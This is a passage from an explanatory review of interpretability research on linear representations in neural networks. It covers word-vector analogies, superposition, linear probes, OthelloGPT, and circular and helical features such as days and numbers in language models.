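If the words in both pairs are equally similar, this means the cosine between the two steps must be greater than 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. Inflectional relations had the most nearly parallel steps, but their average cosine in word2vec was about 0.3, or 73 degrees. Their steps point in somewhat similar directions but are far from identical.

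Even if the arrows between related words share some direction, that doesn't prove that the vectors encode the relation. If all the countries are in one region of the space and all the capitals in another, any arrow from a country to a capital will point roughly the same way, including one from France to Tokyo. Schluter had made a similar complaint about the popular two-dimensional plots in which lines from countries to capitals look parallel. Any two well-separated groups of words can produce such a plot.

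So Fournier and colleagues compared the steps between correct pairs with steps between shuffled pairs, such as France and Tokyo. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two correct steps, chosen at random, are more nearly parallel than two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means that correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that it always does. These are the results for word2vec on BATS:

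| Type of relation | Average cosine, correct pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection clearly passes this test and is the best evidence that the theory describes something real. The encyclopedic relations do much worse than they did on the Google test set. Shuffling their pairs hardly changed how parallel the steps were, so most of that parallelism comes from the positions of the two groups of words. These figures are averages over ten relations, and an individual relation may do better. Derivation scores higher than the encyclopedic relations on pairing consistency but lower on the usual test.

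Pairing consistency and analogy questions also rank the vectors differently. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a database of general knowledge, had the highest pairing consistency of the six sets that Fournier's team tested, reaching 0.924 for inflection. But it got only 36% of the usual analogy questions about inflection right, compared with 69% for word2vec.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig assumed that all word pairs with the same relation share a constant offset. That assumption fails for synonyms and most other lexical relations. A weaker version has held up for grammatical endings, where the offsets tend to point in a common direction but vary in length and exact angle.

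### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Specialists now generally know about the flaw in the scoring. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review of work in psychology and language technology, notes that the method often predicts *b* or *c*. Newer studies mostly examine under what conditions steps agree. For example, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model of language and finds that success depends heavily on how many numbers each vector has.

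Other researchers have applied the test to large language models, where a word's vector varies by layer and context. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) takes the vector at the end of each word and checks whether, for example, Athens − Greece matches Beijing − China. Because a word on its own can be ambiguous, the study puts the same short phrase before every word in a task. It compares the model's original vectors, then repeats the comparison after multiplying them all by a matrix that can emphasise some directions and remove others. A match that appears only after this multiplication would support a weaker claim than the one from 2013, because the shared difference would exist in only part of the space.

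*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) defends a theory from psychology that word-vector arithmetic revived. The theory holds that people solve an analogy by finding the fourth corner of a parallelogram, which *b* − *a* + *c* computes. A 2020 study by Peterson and colleagues compared the parallelogram rule with simple similarity rules on a large set of analogies that people had made up. The parallelogram rule tended to match the most popular answers, but similarity accounted better for the full range of answers. Similarity also accounts for many of the correct answers in word vectors.

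Inside language models, too, whether researchers find linear structure depends on the relation. Lee and colleagues list studies that found it for gender, plurals and capitals, but not for the relation between parts and wholes. One of these studies found it for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives.

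## Mathematical reasons to expect linear structure

The link between linear structure and how often words occur together has a mathematical explanation, at least for word vectors. A proof shows what must follow from its assumptions, so it applies to a real network only as far as the network meets them. For word vectors, the main assumptions are about text, and researchers can check them by counting words. The proofs for large language models cover much less, and part of the case for linear structure in those models comes from very small networks built to study it.

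### Co-occurrence and word vectors

The most popular way to train word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, asks a model to tell real pairs of words from fake ones. The program collects pairs consisting of a word and a context word that appears near it in the text. For every real pair it makes *k* fake ones, keeping the word and drawing a context word at random, with frequent words more likely to come up. Each word has a vector *w*, and a second vector *c* for when it serves as context. The model's estimate of the probability that a pair is real is

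σ(*w* · *c*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*w* · *c*)).

Training adjusts the vectors to make these estimates as accurate as possible. Suppose one particular pair turns up *N* times among the real pairs and *M* times among the fakes. The best estimate is then *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*), which the formula gives when *w* · *c* = log(*N* ÷ *M*). The number of fakes depends only on how common the two words are. On average, it is *k* times the count of the word, times the count of the context word, divided by the total number of real pairs. Substituting this for *M* gives

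*w* · *c* = log [*P*(*w*, *c*) ÷ (*P*(*w*) *P*(*c*))] − log *k*.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than expected by chance. Suppose that "king" is in 1,000 of a million pairs and the context word "throne" is in 500. By chance, 0.5 pairs would contain both. If 50 actually do, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6. With five fakes for each real pair, training pushes the product of the two vectors towards 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0.

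Levy and Goldberg published this derivation in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* in 2014. It means that word2vec compresses a huge table of PMIs, a kind of table that language researchers already used to measure how similar words are.

The derivation assumes vectors long enough for every product to reach its best value independently of the others, but real vectors are much too short. Levy and Goldberg's table for English Wikipedia had 189,533 rows and as many columns, while their vectors had between 100 and 1,000 numbers. With one fake pair per real pair, training ended 31% away from the best possible score with 100 numbers per vector and 7% with 1,000. Training also penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones, so it fits the frequent pairs more accurately. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this weighting is why word2vec did better on analogies than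 a standard compression method that treats every entry in the table equally.

The PMI of *w* and *c* also equals log *P*(*c* | *w*) − log *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c* | *w*) is the probability of finding *c* near *w*. So if we subtract the equation for "queen" from the one for "king", both log *P*(*c*) and log *k* cancel:

(king − queen) · *c* = log [*P*(*c* | king) ÷ *P*(*c* | queen)].

The step between the two words therefore encodes a ratio for every context word. If "his" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", the product with "his" is log 4, or about 1.4. If "throne" is equally common near both, the product with "throne" is 0. For king − queen to equal man − woman, the two pairs need the same ratio for every context word:

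*P*(*c* | king) ÷ *P*(*c* | queen) = *P*(*c* | man) ÷ *P*(*c* | woman).

Several theories start from this condition but add different assumptions. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues modeled a writer as moving at random through a space of meanings and tending to pick words near the current position. They also assumed that word vectors spread out evenly in all directions. From this they derived the link to PMI and showed that small departures from equal ratios do little harm. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* objects that an even spread would make every dimension of the PMI table equally important, whereas in real text a few matter far more than the rest.

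In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped the assumptions about the shape of the space, requiring only that the ratios be equal and that the vectors fully reproduce the PMI table. The same year, Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales started from paraphrase instead. In their definition, "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal" together if much the same words appear near "king" as near "man" and "royal" combined. The vector arithmetic then holds except for explicit error terms, which grow as the paraphrase gets worse.

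None of this explains why the ratios should be equal. The condition nearly restates the analogy in terms of text, so these proofs mostly replace a question about the vectors with one about the language.

### Words as lists of attributes

In their 2025 paper criticising Arora's assumption, Daniel Korchinski and colleagues also tried to explain the ratios. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal. Each attribute multiplies the rate at which two words occur together by its own factor, whatever their other attributes are. Suppose the factor for gender is 1.5 if two words match and 0.5 if they don't, and the factors for royalty are 1.8 and 0.2. The table shows how often four words would then occur near "duchess", where 1 is the rate expected by chance.

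| Word | Rate near "duchess" | Logarithm of the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| king | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | −0.11 |
| queen | 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 | 0.99 |
| man | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −2.30 |
| woman | 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 | −1.20 |

Going from king to queen raises the rate by 1.8, while going from man to woman raises it by only 0.2. But both steps triple the rate, so both add 1.10 to its logarithm. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the analogy holds exactly in this model. This explains the earlier finding that analogies work better with PMI than with raw rates.

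The model also partly explains how the number of entries in a vector affects analogies. Eight attributes give 256 possible words, but vectors with only eight entries solve every analogy in the model if they are built from logarithms. This holds even when the question's own words are allowed as answers. Vectors built from raw rates also encode combinations of attributes, such as feminine-and-royal, so adding entries can make analogies less accurate.

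Most combinations of attributes have no word in real languages, so Korchinski's team deleted 85% of the words at random from a version with twelve attributes. They also added noise to the rates, and the analogies still worked well. The model also accounts for a surprising finding by Chiang and colleagues in 2020, that the analogy between king–queen and man–woman survives even if the training text contains no sentences with both members of such a pair. In the model, a word's vector depends on its rates with all the other words. The pairs that differ only in gender make up 256 of the 65,536 entries in the eight-attribute table, or 0.4%, so losing them changes little. Deleting the matching entries from a table made from Wikipedia also did little damage.

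Dhruva Karkada, a member of the same team, had worked with other colleagues to simplify word2vec enough to solve its training exactly. They found that the vectors gain one direction at a time, starting with those that account for most of the table. The earliest directions already separate broad kinds of meaning, and analogies at first become more accurate as the vectors gain directions.

The model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies. Its central assumption is also more plausible for some relations than for others. The word "many" is more common near plurals whatever the noun, so being plural behaves much like an independent attribute. The relation between countries and capitals is less regular. "Parthenon" should be much more common near "Athens" than near "Greece", but about as common near "Tokyo" as near "Japan". This fits the uneven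 results on analogy tests, where the steps for grammatical endings were by far the most consistent.

### More features than neurons

A word vector represents only one word, but a layer of a larger network has to represent many features of its input at once. Smolensky's 1990 rule for doing this is that the pattern for several things together is the sum of their separate patterns.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tried this on an image network. They added its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its activations for a picture of both. Over ten further examples, the match was significantly closer than the similarity between the two separate pictures. This is an easy test to pass, since a picture of both objects will naturally resemble a picture of either one.

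The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect sums. Under certain conditions, a network that learns to classify its inputs perfectly must represent the underlying features linearly. One condition is that the features can be recovered from the activations, which is a problem if there are more features than neurons. In general, two sums are not enough to determine five unknown numbers. But they may be enough if most of the five are zero, and superposition depends on this exception.

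Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the exception in a tiny network. Its input is a list *x* of feature values, most of them zero. The network squeezes the list into fewer numbers by multiplying it by a matrix *W*, then tries to rebuild it:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*),

where *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *b* is a list of constants. Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. Training makes the squared differences between *x* and *x*′ as small as possible.

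For example, a network might represent three features in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is either 0 or 1. To store the features that are present, the network adds up their directions. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of the total and that feature's direction. Because the directions aren't perpendicular, each reading also picks up −0.5 from every other feature that is present, which is called interference.

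| Features present | Readings | After ReLU | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is present, ReLU removes the interference completely, so the errors come from features that occur together. The network could instead give two of the features an axis each and always output the average value for the third.

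Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average error is 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³ for the triangle and *p*(1 − *p*) for the alternative. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is more than twice as large (0.56 against 0.25). If each is present a tenth of the time, the triangle's error is less than a fifth of the alternative's (0.017 against 0.09). Superposition pays when features are rare, because collisions between two rare features are much rarer still. (A trained network could also adjust the lengths of the directions and the constants, which would move the threshold.)

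Elhage's group found similarly abrupt switches in trained networks. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always present kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Other networks arranged their features as triangles or tetrahedrons. *Toy Models of Superposition* also reports that networks can do at least some computation on features stored this way, but calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The toy networks only had to rebuild a known list of independent features, while a real network has to use features that nobody has listed.

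A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Under the definition in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this isn't superposition because the layer has no more features than dimensions. The cat-and-car neuron would therefore have been weak evidence for superposition even if its original interpretation had held up.

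### How many features can fit

A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane does, because two random directions in it are usually close to perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is a sum of *d* small terms, one for each dimension. Roughly half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the sum has a typical size of 1/√*d*. That is 0.1 for 100 dimensions, an angle about 6 degrees away from perpendicular, and 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions, about half a degree away.

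A space of 10,000 dimensions can hold at most 10,000 mutually perpendicular directions. If cosines of up to 0.1 between pairs are acceptable, a standard calculation with random directions shows that there is room for at least *e*^25, or about 72 billion. For 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in the smallest version of Llama 3.1, the same calculation guarantees only about 28,000.

Small amounts of interference also add up. If 50 features are present and each adds 0.1 to the reading of another feature, the total is 5, which swamps a feature whose own value is 1. Capacity therefore depends on how many features are present at once, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how. The paper separates two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each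 multiplied by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read each value back.

Suppose there are *m* features, at most *k* of them are present in any input, and every reading must be accurate to within a fixed error. The numbers of neurons needed, leaving out constant factors, are as follows.

| How the features are read | Neurons needed |
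| --- | --- |
| By any method | *k* log(*m* ÷ *k*) is enough |
| By weighted sums only | at least (*k*² ÷ log *k*) log(*m* ÷ *k*); *k*² log *m* is enough |

In both cases, the number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold far more features than it has neurons. It grows much faster with *k*, the number of features present at once. Making *k* ten times larger requires roughly ten times as many neurons if any method of reading is allowed, and up to a hundred times as many if only weighted sums are.

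The more efficient methods search for the smallest set of features that could have produced the activations. A network can't easily run such a search between one layer and the next, but a neuron already computes a weighted sum. According to Garg and colleagues, adding a constant to that sum and applying a simple function such as ReLU doesn't save many neurons.

Their upper limit comes from choosing directions at random so that every pair has a cosine below the allowed error divided by *k*. Even if *k* features all interfere with the same sign, the total then stays within the allowed error. For the lower limit, they proved that with too few neurons, some feature must receive strong interference of the same sign from many others. A network that has to do well only on typical inputs might manage with fewer neurons, since positive and negative interference would partly cancel. The result shows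 that such an arrangement is possible, but not that training finds it.

Garg and colleagues also show that the weights used to read one feature need to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that represent the others. Contrary to a common assumption, the directions of different features don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "happy" adds (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The weights (1, −1) read "cat" perfectly, because they give 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1), and the weights (0, 1) likewise read "happy". The direction a feature adds to the activations can therefore differ from the direction used to read it, so "the direction of a feature" can be ambiguous.

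Interference can also make a trained network's weights misleading. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that features write to and read from a residual stream with few dimensions. Two features that never occur together can therefore appear strongly connected because the direction of one overlaps with the weights that read the other. In the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many apparent connections went unused over millions of words and word pieces because the two features were never active together.

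### The last layer and the middle layers

The best-known theorems about linear features in language models concern the last layer, where the design of the model already favours linear structure. To predict the next word, the model multiplies its last layer's activations *h* by a vector *u* for each possible word, then turns the products into probabilities. As a result,

log [*P*(king) ÷ *P*(queen)] = *h* · (*u*(king) − *u*(queen)).

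In a language model's final step, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" are a weighted sum of the activations, whatever the model has learned. In 2024 Yibo Jiang and colleagues used a simplified model of language to show that this step and the usual training objective together encourage linear representations of concepts.

Kiho Park and colleagues, also in 2024, used the same setup to connect three versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the first, pairs of words that differ in a concept such as gender differ by a vector in the same direction. In the second, a linear probe can detect the concept, and in the third, adding a vector changes it. These versions aren't automatically equivalent, partly because angles in the last layer are somewhat arbitrary. If we doubled the first number in every *h* and halved the first number in every *u*, every prediction would stay the same, but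 the angles between directions would change.

Park's team therefore defined a new way to measure angles, the causal inner product. It aims to make two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and language can ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). In practice, they estimate it from the spread of the word vectors:

⟨*v*, *v*′⟩ = *v*ᵀ Cov(*u*)⁻¹ *v*′,

where Cov(*u*) is a table of how the numbers in the word vectors vary together. Multiplying by its inverse evens out the spread, so directions in which words differ a great deal no longer dominate. With this inner product, the three versions fit together, and the concepts they expected to be independent came out nearly perpendicular in the language model LLaMA 2.

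That last result is weaker than it looks. As Lee and colleagues report, Golechha and Nandi pointed out in 2024 that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional space. Evening out the spread can also make random vectors nearly perpendicular, whether or not the concepts are independent. A later paper by Park's group has a similar weakness. It found that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", as a theory of hierarchies predicts. But a comparison that replaces "animal" with a random vector *r* will almost inevitably look different, because (mammal − *r*) · *r* equals mammal · *r*, which is close to zero, minus the squared length of *r*, which is not.

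The theorems also don't cover the middle layers, where experiments find the clearest linear structure. Activations there pass through many non-linear steps before they affect the output, so the equation for "king" and "queen" doesn't apply to them. Lee and colleagues list studies in which linear methods work best in these layers for sentiment, political perspective and several other properties. In one 28-layer model, they worked best at the 15th layer. Several of the best-documented non-linear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer.

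Elhage's group argues more generally that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linear feature in a single step. This is a reason to expect linear features in any layer, but it doesn't prove that they occur, since a network with many layers can take several steps to pick out a feature. Lee and colleagues describe a similar idea, that networks tend to use information that is easy to retrieve, as largely speculative. They consider it an open problem why linearity is clearer in the middle layers.

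### The residual stream and the MLP neurons

The case for superposition may also depend on the part of the network. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, and she limits this claim to well-trained models that are close to full capacity. A model with spare capacity would not need to compress anything.

The residual stream has to compress information. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model, it has 4,096 dimensions, but about 459,000 MLP neurons write to it (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Each neuron has its own output direction, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal.

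A network could in principle correct the noise that superposition in the MLP neurons would cause too, but Linsefors thinks this would probably use more resources than it saved. She also points out that VPD, Goodfire's method for breaking a model's weights into simpler components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If those layers performed more computations than they have neurons, we would expect VPD to find more active components than neurons, provided that it finds most of the components that exist.

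Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. A neuron always writes along the same line, so a neuron that served two unrelated features would add some of both whenever it fired. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, though their method could miss concepts it can't identify. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. Superposition among the neurons should have made the autoencoders' description sparser. The question isn't settled, since Turner and colleagues still describe single neurons as taking part in several features.

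Even in the residual stream, not every neuron can write a separate feature that later layers read. inneratom-ai measured how many MLP neurons a model has to keep active on each word or piece of a word to keep its prediction loss from rising more than 2.9%. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000, or 21.5% of its neurons. Its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions, and no method of reading, linear or not, can recover 286,000 independent values from 5,376 numbers. Many of those neurons must contribute to the same features, or later neurons must cancel what earlier ones wrote.

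## Probes that read properties out of activations

Researchers can test whether a weighted sum of activations recovers a property without knowing how the network stores it. They run many inputs through the network, label each input with the property, and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ is the same function that word2vec uses to turn a number into a probability. In the example with French sentences, the weights (1, −1) and *b* = −1 give a probability of 0.73 for both French sentences and 0.27 for the English one. For a property with several possible values, the probe learns one set of weights for each value and picks the value with the highest score.

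If a probe is accurate on new inputs, the property can be decoded from the activations, but the network may never use it. To show that the network does use it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

The probe may also partly compute the property itself, rather than just read it from the activations. If a layer only copied the words of a sentence, a large enough probe could still learn to pick out the verbs.

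### Random labels as a control

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

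| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe predicted meaningless labels almost as accurately as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on grammar is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Selectivity, the gap between those two accuracies, can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which helps a probe that memorises.

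The random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same random tag, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which prompts the model for the answer, scored 74% on them, although other tests in the study suggested that this method learned less by itself than ordinary probes.

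More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

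*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reasonably takes a probe's high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. However, selectivity doesn't show whether the network uses that property.

### The Othello board

The best-known reversal in this research concerns Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given as a list of squares such as C5 or D6. The network was trained without a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

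Memorisation can't explain this. The team trained another copy of the model without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on those games was still only 0.02%.

Li's team then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, only a little better than the 27–29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network but about 26% wrong on the random one, so the probes hadn't simply learned Othello themselves. The team concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not linearly.

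In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the same network with different labels. Their probes distinguished the current player's discs ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), rather than black from white. The table shows each probe's lowest and highest accuracy across the layers.

| Probe | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
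| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

(Li's linear probes for black and white had done slightly better, at 77–80%. Guessing the most common state of each square at each move gives 61.8%.)

One linear probe can fail while the other succeeds, even on the same activations. Suppose one direction is +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and another is +1 when Black is the current player and −1 when White is. A black disc is then at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc is at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each colour sits at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white, although one does separate the current player's discs from the opponent's. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that found all the empty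 squares and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 75%, which matches the result.

Nanda's team also showed that the network uses these directions. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li's team had already changed the predicted moves with a more complicated edit based on a non-linear probe, which averaged 0.12 errors on the same test.

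Both teams' measurements can be right, and Nanda's team says its results don't contradict the earlier ones. The conclusion about how the network represents the board did change. Legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, though "black" and "white" seemed the obvious features to people. A failed linear probe may therefore mean that researchers chose the wrong feature.

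This lesson could also make the theory impossible to refute, since a supporter can blame any failure on the choice of feature. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem with the law of gravity. A network that stored the square of the distance between two objects would represent distance non-linearly but distance squared linearly. A new definition of a feature therefore needs support beyond a better probe score. The "mine" and "yours" definition in Othello has such support, because it follows from the rules and editing the corresponding directions changed the moves as predicted.

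Other studies have supported the reversal. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and says a linear probe works even on a one-layer version. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that a linear map could align one model's activations closely with another's. This suggests that the models learn similar representations, though it doesn't by itself show what they represent.

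OthelloGPT also uses more than its representation of the board. For positions late in the game, Nanda's team often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves at that stage, so the network may have a simpler way to find them.

### Place, time, sentiment and facts

Linear probes have worked on many properties of ordinary text. Lee and colleagues list studies that probed LLaMA 2 and Pythia models for the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books, and GPT-2 and Pythia models for the sentiment of film reviews. For place and time, accuracy stops improving about halfway through the layers.

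Facts about pairs of things are less consistent. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked when a single linear formula can stand in for a model's recall of a fact. Given "Miles Davis plays the", for example, the model has to get from Miles Davis to "trumpet". The formula is

*o* = *Ws* + *b*,

where *s* is the activation for the subject in a middle layer and *o* is the final activation from which the model predicts the object. The matrix *W* and the constant *b* are the same for every musician. This is a looser requirement than word-vector arithmetic, which adds the same step *b* to every word and has no matrix.

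The team estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the subject's activation so that the model would give another answer, such as "guitar", and measured how often this worked. Success correlated strongly with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training data (*r* = 0.82), and less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred at all. Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for the language model OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. The team could also check versions of the OLMo models saved during training, and the threshold was about the same early and late.

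The result fits the mathematics of word vectors, where linear structure also depends on which words occur together. But frequency may not be the cause, because nobody tested whether changing the training data changes the linear structure, and models also recall frequent facts more accurately. Three models are also too few to show how the threshold depends on model size.

### Circles and helices

Days of the week repeat in a cycle, so they are a natural place to look for a feature that isn't a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) began by defining what would count as a truly multi-dimensional feature. A feature is reducible, and so doesn't count, if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, may be two separate features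 that describe the same place.

A circle doesn't split this way. Place the days at

(cos(2π*d* ÷ 7), sin(2π*d* ÷ 7)),

with *d* = 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). If the first number is 1, the second must be 0, so the two are not independent, and turning the axes doesn't help.

Engels's team searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, grouping dictionary entries that point in similar directions. In both models, they found days and months arranged in order around circles. To see whether the models use the circles, the team prompted them with text such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly. The team then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with its average. In the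 early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months. Finding a circle therefore doesn't show that a model can use it for calendar arithmetic. The search found few other interpretable features of this kind, and the team doesn't know whether they are rare or the method misses them.

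Numbers seem to have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of *a* itself and the pairs

cos(2π*a* ÷ *T*), sin(2π*a* ÷ *T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

They call this a helix, because the representation moves along a line and around several circles as the number increases. On the circle with *T* = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so the position on the circle gives the last digit. Adding numbers means adding angles. For 37 + 48, seven tenths of a turn plus eight tenths is one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 85. With *T* = 2, the sine is always 0 for whole numbers, so the "circle" is two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, and an ordinary linear feature can represent it.

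Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J an addition problem with one number changed, then inserting their fitted activation for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A summary of about the same size, which kept the nine directions in which the activations vary most, raised it by only 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. But in three of five other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine-direction summary, so it probably leaves out something that GPT-J uses.

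### Counting characters

A linear probe can be very accurate even when the representation is curved. On a spiral staircase, you can tell which step you are on from your height alone, although the steps don't lie on a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters are already on the line. It represents this count along a curve, but a linear probe after the first layer still accounted for 98.5% of the count's variance.

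Gurnee's team then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Removing these dimensions harmed the model's predictions of line breaks much more than its other predictions. Replacing a prompt's position on the curve with the position for a different count also changed whether the model broke the line.

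According to the team, a curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between a single line, on which neighbouring counts are too hard to tell apart, and a separate dimension for each count, which would waste space. The final decision is linear, however. The model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

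The exact shape may vary. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) ran a similar analysis on a model that could be fine-tuned, and an ideal helix fitted its character counts with an *R*² of 0.69. Fine-tuning on line breaks raised the *R*² only to 0.73.

### Position as magnitude

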